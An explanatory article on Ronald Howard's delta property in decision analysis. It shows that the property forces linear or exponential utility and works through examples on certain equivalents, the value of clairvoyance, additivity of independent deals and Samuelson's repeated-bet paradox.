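# Howard's delta property and exponential utility

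## What does the delta property say, and where does it stand in Howard's decision analysis?

The delta property is a condition on a person's attitude to risk. A person satisfies it if adding a fixed sum of money to every outcome of a gamble raises the gamble's worth to them by exactly that sum. The property is named after the Greek letter Δ (delta), which stands for the sum.

The term belongs to decision analysis, the discipline that applies probability and a theory of preference to practical choices. Ronald A. Howard was one of its founders. He joined Stanford University in 1965, taught there for decades and died in 2024. He also coined the discipline's name, according to *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson et al., 2026). During a seminar Howard gave at General Electric, a participant asked whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard answered "Of course"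 and spent the night wondering how they could.

### Deals, certain equivalents and utility

A deal is a set of possible money outcomes, each with a probability. Economists call the same thing a gamble or a lottery. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails is a deal.

The certain equivalent of a deal is the sure sum that a person values as much as the deal (economists say "certainty equivalent"). If you would be equally content with $40 or the coin toss, your certain equivalent for the toss is $40. Someone else may agree with you about the odds and still have a certain equivalent of $30, because it depends on the person as well as the odds.

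Expected utility theory connects the two ideas. A utility function u(x) gives a number to each amount of money x. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and you have the deal's expected utility. A person who follows the theory chooses the deal with the highest expected utility, and their certain equivalent for a deal X is the sum whose utility equals that figure:

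u(CE(X)) = E[u(X)]

Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change any choices, so only the shape of the curve matters. The toss for $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50, and a risk-neutral person, whose utility function is a straight line, values it at $50. A risk-averse person, whose curve flattens as money increases, would accept less than $50 for it. A risk-seeking person, whose curve steepens, has a certain equivalent above $50.

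### The condition itself

Write X + Δ for the deal X with the sum Δ added to each of its outcomes. A person satisfies the delta property if

CE(X + Δ) = CE(X) + Δ for every deal X and every sum Δ.

Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, define the delta property by the same equation, with a constant payment c in place of Δ. The sum can be negative, so an entry fee of $20, taken off every outcome, must lower the certain equivalent by $20. The definition is demanding because the equation must hold for every deal and every Δ. If X is a sure sum, the equation holds for anybody, and many people would come close to satisfying it for small deals and small values of Δ.

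If you care only about how much money you end up with, adding Δ to every outcome of a deal is the same as starting with Δ more. Suppose you have $1,000 and face the toss for $100 or nothing. You will finish with $1,100 or $1,000. Adding $50 to both outcomes changes this to $1,150 or $1,050, the same as if you had started with $1,050 and faced the original toss. So a person satisfies the delta property exactly when the value they put on a deal doesn't depend on their wealth.

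Consider first a person with the exponential utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ is their risk tolerance, expressed as a sum of money. A larger ρ makes the curve bend less sharply, which means less aversion to risk. If ρ is $100, the utility of $100 is 0.632 and the utility of nothing is 0, so the toss has an expected utility of 0.316, which is the utility of $37.99. If $50 is added to both outcomes, the utilities of $150 and $50 are 0.777 and 0.393. Their average is 0.585, which is the utility of $87.99, so the certain equivalent has gone up by exactly $50.

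The second person has logarithmic utility, u = ln(total wealth), and owns $100, so the toss would leave them with $200 or $100. The average of ln(200) and ln(100) is ln(√(200 × 100)), so they value this prospect the same as a sure wealth of $141.42, and the toss is worth $41.42 to them. Adding $50 to both outcomes raises the equivalent sure wealth to √(250 × 150) = $193.65 and the value of the toss to $93.65. The value rises by $52.23, which is $2.23 more than the amount added, because the $50 makes this person richer, and a richer person with logarithmic utility minds a $100 swing less. They valued the toss at $8.58 below its expected value before the change and $6.35 below it afterwards. For the person with exponential utility, the gap is $12.01 both times.

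The same sensitivity to wealth that changes a price by a couple of dollars can also reverse a choice. Suppose someone with no money must choose between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Lunch costs $3, and eating it is worth $10 to them. The sure $4 buys lunch and leaves $1, for a total value of $11. The gamble is worth $17 half the time (lunch plus $7 in change) and nothing otherwise, which averages $8.50, so they take the $4.

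If $3 is added to every outcome, the choice is between $7 for sure and an even chance of $13 or $3, and they can now eat whichever option they pick. The sure sum is worth $14 in all, while the gamble is worth $20 or $10, an average of $15, so they take the gamble. An investor who satisfied the delta property would have valued both options $3 higher and kept to the original choice.

The delta property concerns only shifts, so doubling every outcome need not double the certain equivalent. For the person with a risk tolerance of $100, a toss for $200 or nothing is worth $56.62, well short of twice the $37.99 that a toss for $100 or nothing is worth. Howard's co-author Ali Abbas brought shifts and changes of scale into a single scheme in *Invariant Utility Functions and Certain Equivalent Transformations* (2007). In this scheme, applying a continuous monotonic transformation (one that always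 rises or always falls) to the outcomes transforms the certain equivalent in the same way. The delta property is the case where the transformation adds a constant.

A risk-seeking person can also satisfy the delta property. The *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* (2025) from K. L. Poh's decision analysis course at the National University of Singapore include a character called Mad Dog, whose utility function, u(x) = 2^(x/50), satisfies the property. The curve steepens as x grows, so he is risk-seeking. He values a deal with a 0.7 chance of winning $80 and a 0.3 chance of losing $40 at $59.90, which is more than its expected value of $44.

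The delta property rules out most of the utility functions a person might have. Shachter and Mandelbaum point out that it makes deals much simpler to value but requires the utility function to be linear or exponential.

### An optional condition, and the party problem

*Foundations of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Abbas, 2015) covers the discipline in forty chapters. (Pearson published the textbook in January 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, so citations use both years.) Chapter 8 contains the "rules of actional thought", Howard's version of the axioms behind expected utility. Chapter 9 introduces the party problem, the book's running example. Chapter 10 adds a value measure, normally money, and chapter 11 covers risk attitude, the subject the delta property belongs to.

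There are five rules. A person must describe each deal by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. They must be able to rank the outcomes from best to worst. Given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, they must be able to name a probability of getting the best rather than the worst that would make the deal as good as getting the middle one for sure. They must be willing to swap the middle outcome for that deal wherever it occurs. Finally, if two deals offer the same two outcomes, they must choose the one with the higher probability of the outcome they prefer.

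The delta property is a further condition, which someone who accepts these five rules may still reject. None of the rules mentions wealth or adding money, and a person with logarithmic utility obeys all five but fails the delta property. So does Paulina, another character in Poh's exercises, who has $1,000 and the utility function u(w) = w²/10,000, where w is total wealth. Because her function is neither exponential nor linear, Poh includes her $1,000 in every step of the solution. The textbook's arrangement fits this reading. Howard and Abbas give chapter 22 to the logarithmic u-curve ("u-curve" is their name for a utility function) and chapter 23 to u-curves whose risk tolerance changes linearly with wealth. If the delta property were one of the rules, a rational person could not have a logarithmic u-curve.

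The party problem shows what the condition means for a single decision. Kim is planning a party for tomorrow and has to choose between the garden, the porch and the house. She thinks the chance of sunshine is 0.4. In *IE5203 Decision Analysis Lab II*, a software exercise for Poh's course, Kim has put a dollar value on each combination of place and weather, and her utility function is u(x) = (4/3)(1 − 2^(−x/50)). That function is exponential, with a risk tolerance of 50/ln 2, or about $72, so Kim satisfies the delta property. Her certain equivalents follow from the figures in the exercise:

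| Location | Value if sunny (0.4) | Value if rainy (0.6) | Expected value | Kim's certain equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | $100 | $0 | $40 | $25.73 |
| Porch | $90 | $20 | $48 | $40.60 |
| Indoors | $40 | $50 | $46 | $45.83 |

Kim should hold the party indoors. A risk-neutral host with the same values would choose the porch, which has the highest expected value but depends more on the weather.

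Suppose an aunt promises Kim $50 whatever happens. All three certain equivalents rise by $50, to $75.73, $90.60 and $95.83, and the party stays indoors. No gift of any size would change that. A host with Kim's values and probabilities but logarithmic utility and $200 in wealth would also choose indoors, valuing the house at $45.95 and the porch at $45.70. With another $100 beforehand, this host would value the porch at $46.35 and the house at $45.97, and would move the party to the porch. An adviser would therefore need to know this host's wealth, but not Kim's, before recommending a location.

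Poh's lecture notes present these ideas in the same order as the textbook. The party problem is in chapter 4, and the exercises on risk tolerance and the delta property accompany chapter 6.

### Howard's earlier use of the property

Howard relied on the condition long before the textbook appeared. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had invented policy iteration, a procedure for finding the best long-run policy in a Markov decision process. Such a process moves at random between states and yields a reward at each move, while a decision maker chooses actions that change the odds. At Stanford he worked closely with James Matheson, who headed the Decision Analysis Group that the nearby Stanford Research Institute set up in 1966.

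Howard and Matheson later brought risk attitude into Markov decision processes. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), they looked for the policy with the highest certain equivalent, where earlier work had maximised the expected reward. Their abstract describes the decision maker's attitude as "constant risk sensitivity". In *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*, a reader's summary of the article, the starting assumption appears as the "delta property": when all the prizes in a lottery increase by the same amount, the certain equivalent increases by that amount too.

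The delta property is useful when a process pays rewards over time because it makes the best action today depend only on the current state and the time remaining. Rewards already received add a fixed sum to an uncertain future, and for most utility functions the best action would also depend on the size of that sum.

In a 1984 paper on decisions that carry a chance of death, Howard again used an exponential utility function for money. For a risk-averse person, this function levels off towards a ceiling, which limits how much utility any payment can add. So above a certain probability of death, about 10% in Howard's example, no amount of money would persuade the decision maker to take the risk.

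Howard's colleagues also used the term. Shachter worked in Engineering-Economic Systems, the Stanford department that Howard had joined in 1965, and he and Mandelbaum treat the delta property as an established notion. Howard's textbook with Abbas was slow to appear. In *The Foundations of Decision Analysis Revisited*, Howard (2007) cites his 1998 Stanford course notes, *Foundations of Professional Decision Analysis*, as a manuscript still in preparation, and their title suggests that they were a forerunner of the textbook.

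The mathematics behind the property predates all of these works except Howard's thesis. Shachter and Mandelbaum credit John Pratt, who published in 1964, with the theorem that ties the property to linear and exponential utility. Economists call the attitude Pratt described constant absolute risk aversion.

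## Why does it force utility to be linear or exponential?

For a person who maximises expected utility, the delta property determines the shape of the utility function except for one number. The proof compares u(x) with a shifted copy, u(x + Δ).

### The proof

Assume that u has two continuous derivatives and that the first derivative is always positive, so more money is always better. Shachter and Mandelbaum state the theorem under the same assumptions. Fix an amount of money Δ and write v(x) for u(x + Δ).

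The functions u and v give every deal the same certain equivalent. Let c be the certain equivalent of a deal X under v. Then u(c + Δ) = E[u(X + Δ)], so c + Δ is the certain equivalent of X + Δ under u. By the delta property, this certain equivalent is also CE(X) + Δ, where CE(X) is the certain equivalent of X under u, so c = CE(X).

Two utility functions that agree on every certain equivalent can differ only in their zero and their scale. Take a low amount L, a high amount H and any x between them. For some probability p, a deal that pays H with probability p and L otherwise has x as its certain equivalent. Since u and v agree about this deal, u(x) lies a fraction p of the way from u(L) to u(H), and v(x) lies the same fraction of the way from v(L) to v(H). So v equals u times a positive constant, plus another constant. (A paper on information theory, *Uniqueness of Nonextensive entropy under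 Renyi's Recipe*, includes a general theorem on when two functions produce the same average.) The constants may depend on Δ:

u(x + Δ) = α(Δ)u(x) + β(Δ), with α(Δ) > 0.

Differentiating in x gives u'(x + Δ) = α(Δ)u'(x), and differentiating again gives u''(x + Δ) = α(Δ)u''(x). Divide the second equation by the first, and α(Δ) cancels:

u''(x + Δ)/u'(x + Δ) = u''(x)/u'(x).

This holds for every Δ, so the ratio u''/u' has the same value everywhere. Call that value −r. If r is zero, u' is constant and u is a straight line. Otherwise u'(x) = u'(0)e^(−rx), and integration gives u(x) = a − b·e^(−rx), where b = u'(0)/r. Writing ρ for 1/r puts the function in its usual form:

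u(x) = a − b·exp(−x/ρ).

For the converse, set the utility of the certain equivalent equal to the expected utility of the deal. The constants a and b drop out, which leaves

CE(X) = −ρ ln Σ pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/ρ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the outcome xᵢ. Adding Δ to every outcome multiplies each term of the sum by exp(−Δ/ρ). The logarithm turns this factor into −Δ/ρ, and multiplying by −ρ turns it into Δ. With linear utility the certain equivalent is the expected value, which obviously rises by Δ too.

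Logarithmic utility doesn't satisfy the equation with α and β. The logarithms of $100, $141.42 and $200 are equally spaced, 0.347 apart. Adding $50 to each amount changes the gaps to 0.244 and 0.267, but multiplying the logarithms by one constant and adding another would keep the gaps equal.

Derivatives keep the proof short, but the theorem holds without them. We can choose the zero of utility so that u(0) = 0, which gives β(Δ) = u(Δ). Then u(x + y) equals both α(y)u(x) + u(y) and α(x)u(y) + u(x), so u(x)[1 − α(y)] = u(y)[1 − α(x)]. Unless α is always 1, this makes u proportional to 1 − α(x). A shift of x followed by a shift of y is a shift of x + y, so α(x + y) = α(x)α(y). The only continuous positive functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials. If α is always 1, then u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y), and u is linear.

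This version needs only that u is continuous and increasing. Continuity follows from the definition of the delta property, which assumes that every deal has a certain equivalent. *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* (Harvey, 1987) shows that, when utility is increasing, every deal has a certain equivalent exactly when the utility function is continuous.

Harvey also reduces the set of deals that need checking. Suppose a person names the probability p at which winning h with probability p, and losing h otherwise, is as good as not gambling. If their p for each h is the same whatever sum they start from, their utility must be linear or exponential, and Harvey doesn't have to assume continuity. An alternative test is whether their certain equivalent for an even chance of winning or losing h is the same whatever sum they start from. Continuity matters for this test, as Harvey shows by constructing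 a discontinuous increasing function that passes it but is neither linear nor exponential.

Even-chance deals are also enough in Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects*. They point out that replacing each outcome with its logarithm turns the theorem into another well-known one, in which utility must be a logarithm or a power if multiplying all outcomes by a positive factor never breaks an indifference.

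A weaker condition allows other utility functions too. Farquhar and Nakamura's *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* (1987) studies a more general property that six kinds of function satisfy: linear, exponential, quadratic, the sum of two exponentials, and the sum or the product of a linear function and an exponential.

### What the risk tolerance does

For exponential utility, −u''/u', the economists' measure of absolute risk aversion, is constant and equals 1/ρ, where ρ is the risk tolerance. The same calculation gives a risk tolerance for any smooth utility curve, but it changes with wealth unless the curve is linear or exponential. Poh's *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* includes several examples. For u = ln w, the risk tolerance is w. For the quadratic u = w − βw², it is (1 − 2βw)/2β, which shrinks as a risk-averse person gets richer.

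As ρ grows without limit, the exponential curve straightens and the certain equivalent approaches the expected value. As ρ falls towards zero, the certain equivalent approaches the worst outcome. A negative ρ describes a risk-seeking person, and b must then also be negative for u to keep rising. Mad Dog, whose utility is 2^(x/50), has a risk tolerance of about −$72, the negative of Kim's in the party problem. The deal he values at $59.90 would be worth $20.44 to Kim.

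For quick work there is an approximation:

CE(X) ≈ mean − variance/(2ρ).

The table applies both formulas to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, which has a mean of $50 and a variance of 2,500.

| Risk tolerance ρ | Exact certain equivalent | Mean − variance/(2ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.93 | −$75.00 |
| $50 | $28.31 | $25.00 |
| $100 | $37.99 | $37.50 |
| $500 | $47.50 | $47.50 |
| No limit (linear utility) | $50.00 | $50.00 |
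| −$100 | $62.01 | $62.50 |

The approximation works well when the spread of outcomes is small compared with the risk tolerance ρ. When ρ is $10, it gives a negative value to a deal that cannot lose money. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2017) gives the version for any smooth utility function, which replaces 1/ρ with the absolute risk aversion at the mean.

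The formula is exact for an exponential utility function and a normally distributed deal. If X has mean m and variance s², the expected value of exp(−X/ρ) is exp(−m/ρ + s²/(2ρ²)), and multiplying its logarithm by −ρ gives m − s²/(2ρ).

With other distributions, skewness matters too. Suppose one deal has a 0.1 chance of winning $90 and a 0.9 chance of losing $10, and a second has a 0.1 chance of losing $90 and a 0.9 chance of winning $10. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 900, so at a risk tolerance of $100 the approximation gives −$4.50 for both. The exact figures are −$3.47 for the first deal, which resembles a lottery ticket, and −$5.86 for the second, which resembles going without insurance.

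Bäuerle and Rieder describe a second way to calculate the exact certain equivalent for a risk-averse person. Any set of probabilities gives a total, which is the expected value under those probabilities plus ρ times their relative entropy, a measure of how far they depart from the true ones. The certain equivalent is the lowest possible total. For the $100 toss at a risk tolerance of $100, the total is lowest when the chance of heads is cut from 0.5 to 0.269. The expected value is then $26.89 and the entropy term is $11.09, which add up to $37.99 after rounding. Bäuerle and Rieder interpret this as a game against nature, in which nature picks the probabilities. A larger ρ penalizes departures from the true probabilities more heavily, so a person with a large ρ faces odds close to the true ones.

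### One answer fixes it

Because ρ is the only free number, one indifference is enough to find it. Suppose a person is indifferent between nothing and a deal that wins x with probability p and loses x otherwise. Then

1 = p·exp(−x/ρ) + (1 − p)·exp(x/ρ).

Write z for exp(x/ρ), and this becomes the quadratic (1 − p)z² − z + p = 0. Its roots are z = 1, which no finite ρ can produce, and z = p/(1 − p). So

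ρ = x / ln(p/(1 − p)).

In Poh's exercises, Susan is indifferent when x is $2 and p is 0.8, so her risk tolerance is 2/ln 4, or $1.44. John, also in the exercises, has the utility function 1 − 3^(−x/50) and needs a 0.75 chance of winning before he will risk $50 to win $50. The formula gives him a risk tolerance of 50/ln 3, about $45.51, which matches his utility function. If p is 0.5, utility is linear, and a lower p means a negative risk tolerance.

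Susan's answers at other stakes test whether she satisfies the delta property. Under the formula, the odds a person demands, p/(1 − p), equal exp(x/ρ), so doubling the stake squares the odds. Susan asked for 4 to 1 at $2, so she should ask for 16 to 1 at $4 and 64 to 1 at $6. If she doesn't, either her utility function isn't exponential over that range or her first answer was careless. Small errors matter, because an answer of 0.75 would have put her risk tolerance at $1.82, and 0.85 would have put it at $1.15.

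Decision analysts often use an easier question, asking for the largest sum R for which the person would accept an even chance of winning R or losing R/2, and take R as the risk tolerance. If the true risk tolerance is ρ and y = exp(R/(2ρ)), indifference requires y³ − 2y² + 1 = 0, whose only positive root other than 1 is the golden ratio, 1.618. So R = 2ρ ln 1.618, or about 0.96ρ. If a person's R is $1,000, their risk tolerance is $1,039. The shortcut is off by only 4%, far less than the likely error in the person's answer.

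Harvey suggests a method that needs no answer from the decision maker. The analyst works out the best option for every attitude to risk they might have, and reports where the best option changes. In the party problem, the porch becomes better than the house above a risk tolerance of about $282. Kim's is $72, so an analyst could have misjudged it badly and still given her the right advice.

### Who proved it

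The theorem began as a result about averages. In 1929 Oscar Chisini defined the mean of some measurements as the number that could replace every one of them without changing a chosen function of them all. Choosing a sum gives the ordinary average, while choosing a sum of exponentials gives the exponential mean, which has the same form as the certain equivalent under exponential utility. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) tell this history in *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*

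In 1930 Andrei Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently found the general form of a mean. They required a mean to be continuous and increasing, not to depend on the order of the measurements, and to equal x when every measurement is x. Replacing some of the measurements with their own mean also had to leave the overall mean unchanged. Every such mean has the form f⁻¹(average of f(x)) for some continuous increasing f. If f is a utility function, this is the certain equivalent of a deal with equally likely outcomes.

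De Finetti extended the result to unequal weights in 1931 and tried to connect means with certain equivalents. In *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, Muliere and Parmigiani (1993) describe a debate on the two notions involving Kolmogorov, de Finetti and, in a sense, Frank Ramsey. Muliere and Parmigiani think its results anticipated modern theories of rational choice.

The step from a general f to a linear or exponential one also dates from 1930. Bleichrodt and colleagues trace it to a page of Nagumo's paper and list Johann Pfanzagl's 1959 theorem among later versions. Pfanzagl called the condition a "consistency axiom" and, by Harvey's account, assumed continuity. John Pratt (1964) and Kenneth Arrow (1971) assumed two continuous derivatives. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* made the result part of a wider theory that covers the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk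 and the idea that risk aversion falls as wealth rises.

Financial mathematicians now call the condition translation invariance or cash additivity, and they still use the Kolmogorov–Nagumo–de Finetti theorem. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) combines the two to study how risk measures should behave over time.

### Without expected utility

The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility, which the delta property alone does not guarantee. Someone who values every deal at its worst outcome satisfies the delta property, because adding $50 to every outcome adds $50 to the worst one. So does someone who values every deal at its median. Neither person's values fit a linear or exponential utility function. Both break Howard's rule that, given three outcomes, a person must be able to name a probability of getting the best instead of the worst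 that makes the deal as good as getting the middle one for certain. For the first person, the deal is worth the worst outcome at any probability below one and the best outcome at a probability of one, so no probability makes it worth the middle outcome. For the second, the value makes the same jump at a probability of one half.

De Finetti had already noticed that the median isn't a Kolmogorov–Nagumo mean. For example, five equally likely outcomes of $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40 have a median of $20. The median of $0, $10 and $30 is $10, but replacing each of those three with $10 lowers the median of all five to $10.

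Menahem Yaari proposed a less extreme alternative in 1987. In his model, utility is linear in money, but the weight a person gives an outcome can differ from its probability. Suppose the weight on the better of two outcomes is the square of its probability. The toss for $100 or nothing is then worth $25, and with $50 added to both outcomes it is worth $75. The delta property holds because the weights add up to one and depend only on the outcomes' probabilities and ranking, which don't change when the same amount is added to every outcome. Unlike with exponential utility, doubling the outcomes also doubles the deal's value to this person.

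Yaari's model gives up Howard's rule that equivalents can be swapped. The person just described values an even chance of $100 or $25 at $43.75. They also value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $25, so under Howard's rule they should be willing to replace the $25 with that toss. That would leave a 0.75 chance of $100, which they value at $56.25 rather than $43.75.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, ask what can replace expected utility. They remark that the delta property, which they call wealth invariance, "imposes very little structure on its own", and cite the median as an example of a valuation that satisfies it. So they strengthen it by requiring that the value of two independent deals together equal the sum of their separate values, and that the value of a deal never fall when its outcomes improve. The delta property is the special case of the first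 requirement in which one deal is a sure amount. They prove that every valuation that meets both requirements is a weighted average of exponential certain equivalents with different risk tolerances, where the average may also include the expected value, the worst outcome and the best outcome. The valuation can agree with expected utility only when all the weight falls on one of these.

These averages allow behaviour that no single exponential curve can produce. For example, a person might average the certain equivalents for risk tolerances of $100 and −$100. They would value the 0.1 chance of winning $90, with a loss of $10 otherwise, at $1.19, so they would buy the lottery ticket. They would value the reversed deal at −$1.19, so they would pay to insure against it. The delta property holds in both cases. Mu and colleagues give a similar example about uncertain delays, in which a person avoids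 a small chance of a long wait but gambles when a long wait is nearly certain.

All these models take the probabilities as known. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) considers people who weight events without having definite probabilities for them, and lets the weights vary with the option's certain equivalent. Within this class, adding a constant to every outcome raises the certain equivalent by that constant if and only if the weights are the same at every level. Ozbek measures outcomes in utility, so the condition matches Howard's only for a person whose utility is linear in money. He relates it to a finding by Marinacci, Principi and Stanca in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) that, in choices over time, translation invariance makes a person's attitude to ambiguity constant across levels of welfare.

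## What does it make easier to work out?

The delta property lets an analyst take a fixed sum out of a deal, value what remains, and add the sum back. The sum may be a price, a fee for information, the result of another deal, or money won earlier.

### Buying and selling prices

A person's selling price for a deal they own is its certain equivalent. Their buying price b for a deal X they don't own is the amount that makes buying it as good as doing nothing, so CE(X − b) = 0. Under the delta property, CE(X − b) = CE(X) − b, so the buying price also equals the certain equivalent. With a risk tolerance of $100, a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing has a buying and selling price of $37.99, whatever the person's wealth.

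A person with logarithmic utility who has $100 and owns the same toss would sell it for no less than $41.42. If they had only the $100, the most they would pay for the toss is the b that solves √((200 − b)(100 − b)) = 100, which is $38.20. The prices differ because the buyer starts out poorer than the owner, and with logarithmic utility a poorer person is more averse to the same risk.

The buying price can also exceed the selling price. Poh's *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* includes a risk-seeking person with $200 and the utility function w²/2,000, who would sell a particular deal for as little as $22.56 but pay up to $22.99 for it. Paying for the deal makes this person poorer, which strengthens their taste for risk.

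In another exercise, a go-between buys a deal from Daniel and sells it to the risk-seeking Mad Dog. Daniel would sell it for $14 and Mad Dog would pay $59.90, so the go-between could earn $45.90. Poh needs Daniel's wealth of $20 to calculate Daniel's price, but doesn't need Mad Dog's wealth of $75 to calculate his, because Mad Dog satisfies the delta property.

### The value of clairvoyance

The value of clairvoyance is the most a person should pay to learn an uncertain fact before deciding. Because it is a buying price, a similar shortcut applies, and it equals the certain equivalent with free information minus the certain equivalent without it.

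In Poh's exercises, Rex has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $5,000. He can take $250 or enter a venture. The venture has a 0.3 chance of paying $275; otherwise, he must choose between $107 for sure and an even chance of $375 or $100. He would take the even chance, which is worth $235.61 to him, and this makes the whole venture worth $247.39. So without information he takes the $250.

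Suppose a clairvoyant tells him at the start how the even chance would turn out. If it would pay $375, the venture is worth $344.79 and he enters. If it would pay $100, he takes the $250. He thinks the two reports equally likely, so his certain equivalent with free information is $297.17, and the information is worth $47.17.

A fee would reduce every outcome of the informed tree by the same amount. This would lower the certain equivalent by that amount without changing his choices, so he breaks even at a fee of $297.17 − $250 = $47.17.

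The value of the report also depends on when it arrives. If it would reach Rex only after he had entered the venture, it would raise the venture's value to $249.92. He would still take the $250, so the information is worth nothing.

Subtraction gives the wrong answer for Paulina, who has $1,000 and the utility function w²/10,000. A fee leaves her poorer on every branch, which changes how much each gamble is worth to her and could change her choices. Poh puts a fee of $15 into her tree, works through it again and finds that she should pay. To find the most she should pay, an analyst has to solve for the fee that leaves her indifferent, which is $44.66. Subtraction would give $44.62. For a person with logarithmic utility and $100, the correct figure is $43.07 and subtraction gives $43.53. These errors are small, and the extra work and the need to know the client's wealth may matter more to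 an analyst.

LaValle proved in 1968 that the value of information is independent of wealth if and only if utility is linear or exponential. For other utility functions, the value of information has no general tendency to rise or fall as people get richer. Abbas and Hazen recount this result in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*.

Abbas and Hazen compare three measures of the value of information: its buying price, the rise in the certain equivalent when the information is free, and the corresponding rise in expected utility. They ask when these measures rank sources of information in the same order. Their results for a single decision come largely from earlier work by Hazen and Sounderpandian, but their results across decisions are new.

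| Measures compared | Utility functions for which they agree within one decision | Utility functions for which they agree across decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Buying price and rise in certain equivalent | Linear or exponential | Linear or exponential |
| Buying price and rise in expected utility | Linear or exponential | Linear only |
| Rise in certain equivalent and rise in expected utility | All | Linear only |

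In the first row, the two measures are equal. To prove that no other utility function makes them equal, Abbas and Hazen build simple choices between a sure sum and a deal. If the measures are equal in all of these choices, the delta property holds, so utility must be linear or exponential.

In their main example, two departments share an exponential utility function. Department 1 can do nothing or accept an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Department 2 can take $1,000 or accept a deal with a 0.9 chance of winning $2,000 and a 0.1 chance of losing $2,000. Each could learn the outcome of its own deal before choosing. For risk tolerances between $2,200 and $4,850, this information has a higher buying price in department 2 but raises expected utility more in department 1.

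At a risk tolerance of $3,000, for instance, the buying price is $459 in department 1 and $623 in department 2, but expected utility rises by 0.142 in department 1 and only 0.123 in department 2. Department 2 starts from a certain equivalent of $1,261, where each extra dollar adds less utility than it does at department 1's starting point of zero. A manager who compared the two rises in utility would therefore wrongly choose the study in department 1.

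### Independent deals

If X and Y are independent, a person with the delta property values the two together at the sum of their separate values:

CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y).

If Y is settled first and pays y, what remains is X with y added to every outcome, which is worth CE(X) + y by the delta property. This holds for every y, because the result of Y doesn't change the probabilities in X. Replacing what remains by its certain equivalent in each case turns the pair into Y with the fixed sum CE(X) added. By the delta property again, that is worth CE(X) + CE(Y).

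The replacement step relies on Howard's rule that equivalents can be swapped. Yaari's model doesn't include that rule, so additivity can fail there. With the squared weights described earlier, one toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25, but two independent tosses are together worth $62.50 rather than $50.

Shachter and Mandelbaum derive the sum from the exponential formula, using the fact that the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. They also show that the certain equivalent of a deal multiplied by k is k times the certain equivalent of the original deal at a risk tolerance divided by k. For example, a coin toss for $200 or nothing is worth $56.62 at a risk tolerance of $100. This is twice $28.31, the value of a toss for $100 or nothing at a risk tolerance of $50.

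Bets must be independent for their separate values to add up. At a risk tolerance of $100, two bets that each pay $100 or nothing on the toss of a separate coin are worth $75.98 together. If both bets are on heads in the same toss, they amount to a single bet for $200 and are worth $56.62. If one is on heads and the other on tails in the same toss, together they pay $100 for certain.

When certain equivalents add up, a company can let each independent department make its own choice, provided that each uses the company's risk tolerance. The best choice in every department then gives the best total. Abbas and Hazen prove this for linear and exponential utility. They also show that the buying prices of information stay the same when headquarters analyses both departments' choices in a single tree, although the rises in expected utility can change. At a risk tolerance of $3,000, the rise from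 department 1's information falls from 0.142 to 0.093 while the rise from department 2's stays at 0.123, so their ranking reverses.

In Poh's exercises, Burke has $20 and logarithmic utility. Deal A is an even chance of winning $15 or losing $9, and he values it at −$0.38. Deal B is an even chance of winning $25 or losing $10, and he values it at $1.21. He values the pair at −$4.76, because losing both would leave him with $1. A person with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $20 values the deals at −$0.40 and $0.66, and the pair at their sum, $0.26.

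Letting agents decide separately would be dangerous for Burke. Suppose two agents each accept an independent copy of deal B for him, because one copy on its own is worth having. He then has a one-in-four chance of ending with nothing, which is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility.

### Repeated bets

Additivity has the awkward consequence that if a bet has a negative value to a person with the delta property, 100 independent copies of it have 100 times that negative value.

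Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, describes offering lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such tosses. A person with exponential utility would refuse a single toss if their risk tolerance was below about $208. With a risk tolerance of $200, they would value one toss at −$1.65 and 100 tosses at −$165, even though the 100 tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a one in 2,300 chance of losing money.

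This valuation depends on extremely unlikely results. Exponential utility gives large losses so much weight that most of the series' expected disutility comes from outcomes with around 82 losses, although the chance of 82 or more is about one in 30 billion.

Samuelson thought his colleague's answer was a fallacy. His theorem covers anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the bet at every wealth level the series could reach. Such a person would refuse the last toss whatever the earlier results, so a series of 100 is no better for them than a series of 99. The same reasoning applies to the 99th toss, and so on back to the first, so they should refuse the whole series. A person with the delta property who refuses the bet once meets Samuelson's condition, because their answer never changes with wealth.

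Other people may not meet this condition. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series of bets could be worth accepting if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross argued that accepting a long series of good bets while refusing each one alone is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

But falling risk aversion doesn't guarantee this pattern. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculated how much wealth people need before they will accept Samuelson's bet. With the utility function −1/w, they need $401 for one toss and $1,103 for eleven, so someone whose wealth is between those amounts would accept one toss but refuse eleven. Under the delta property, anyone who wants one toss wants as many as possible.

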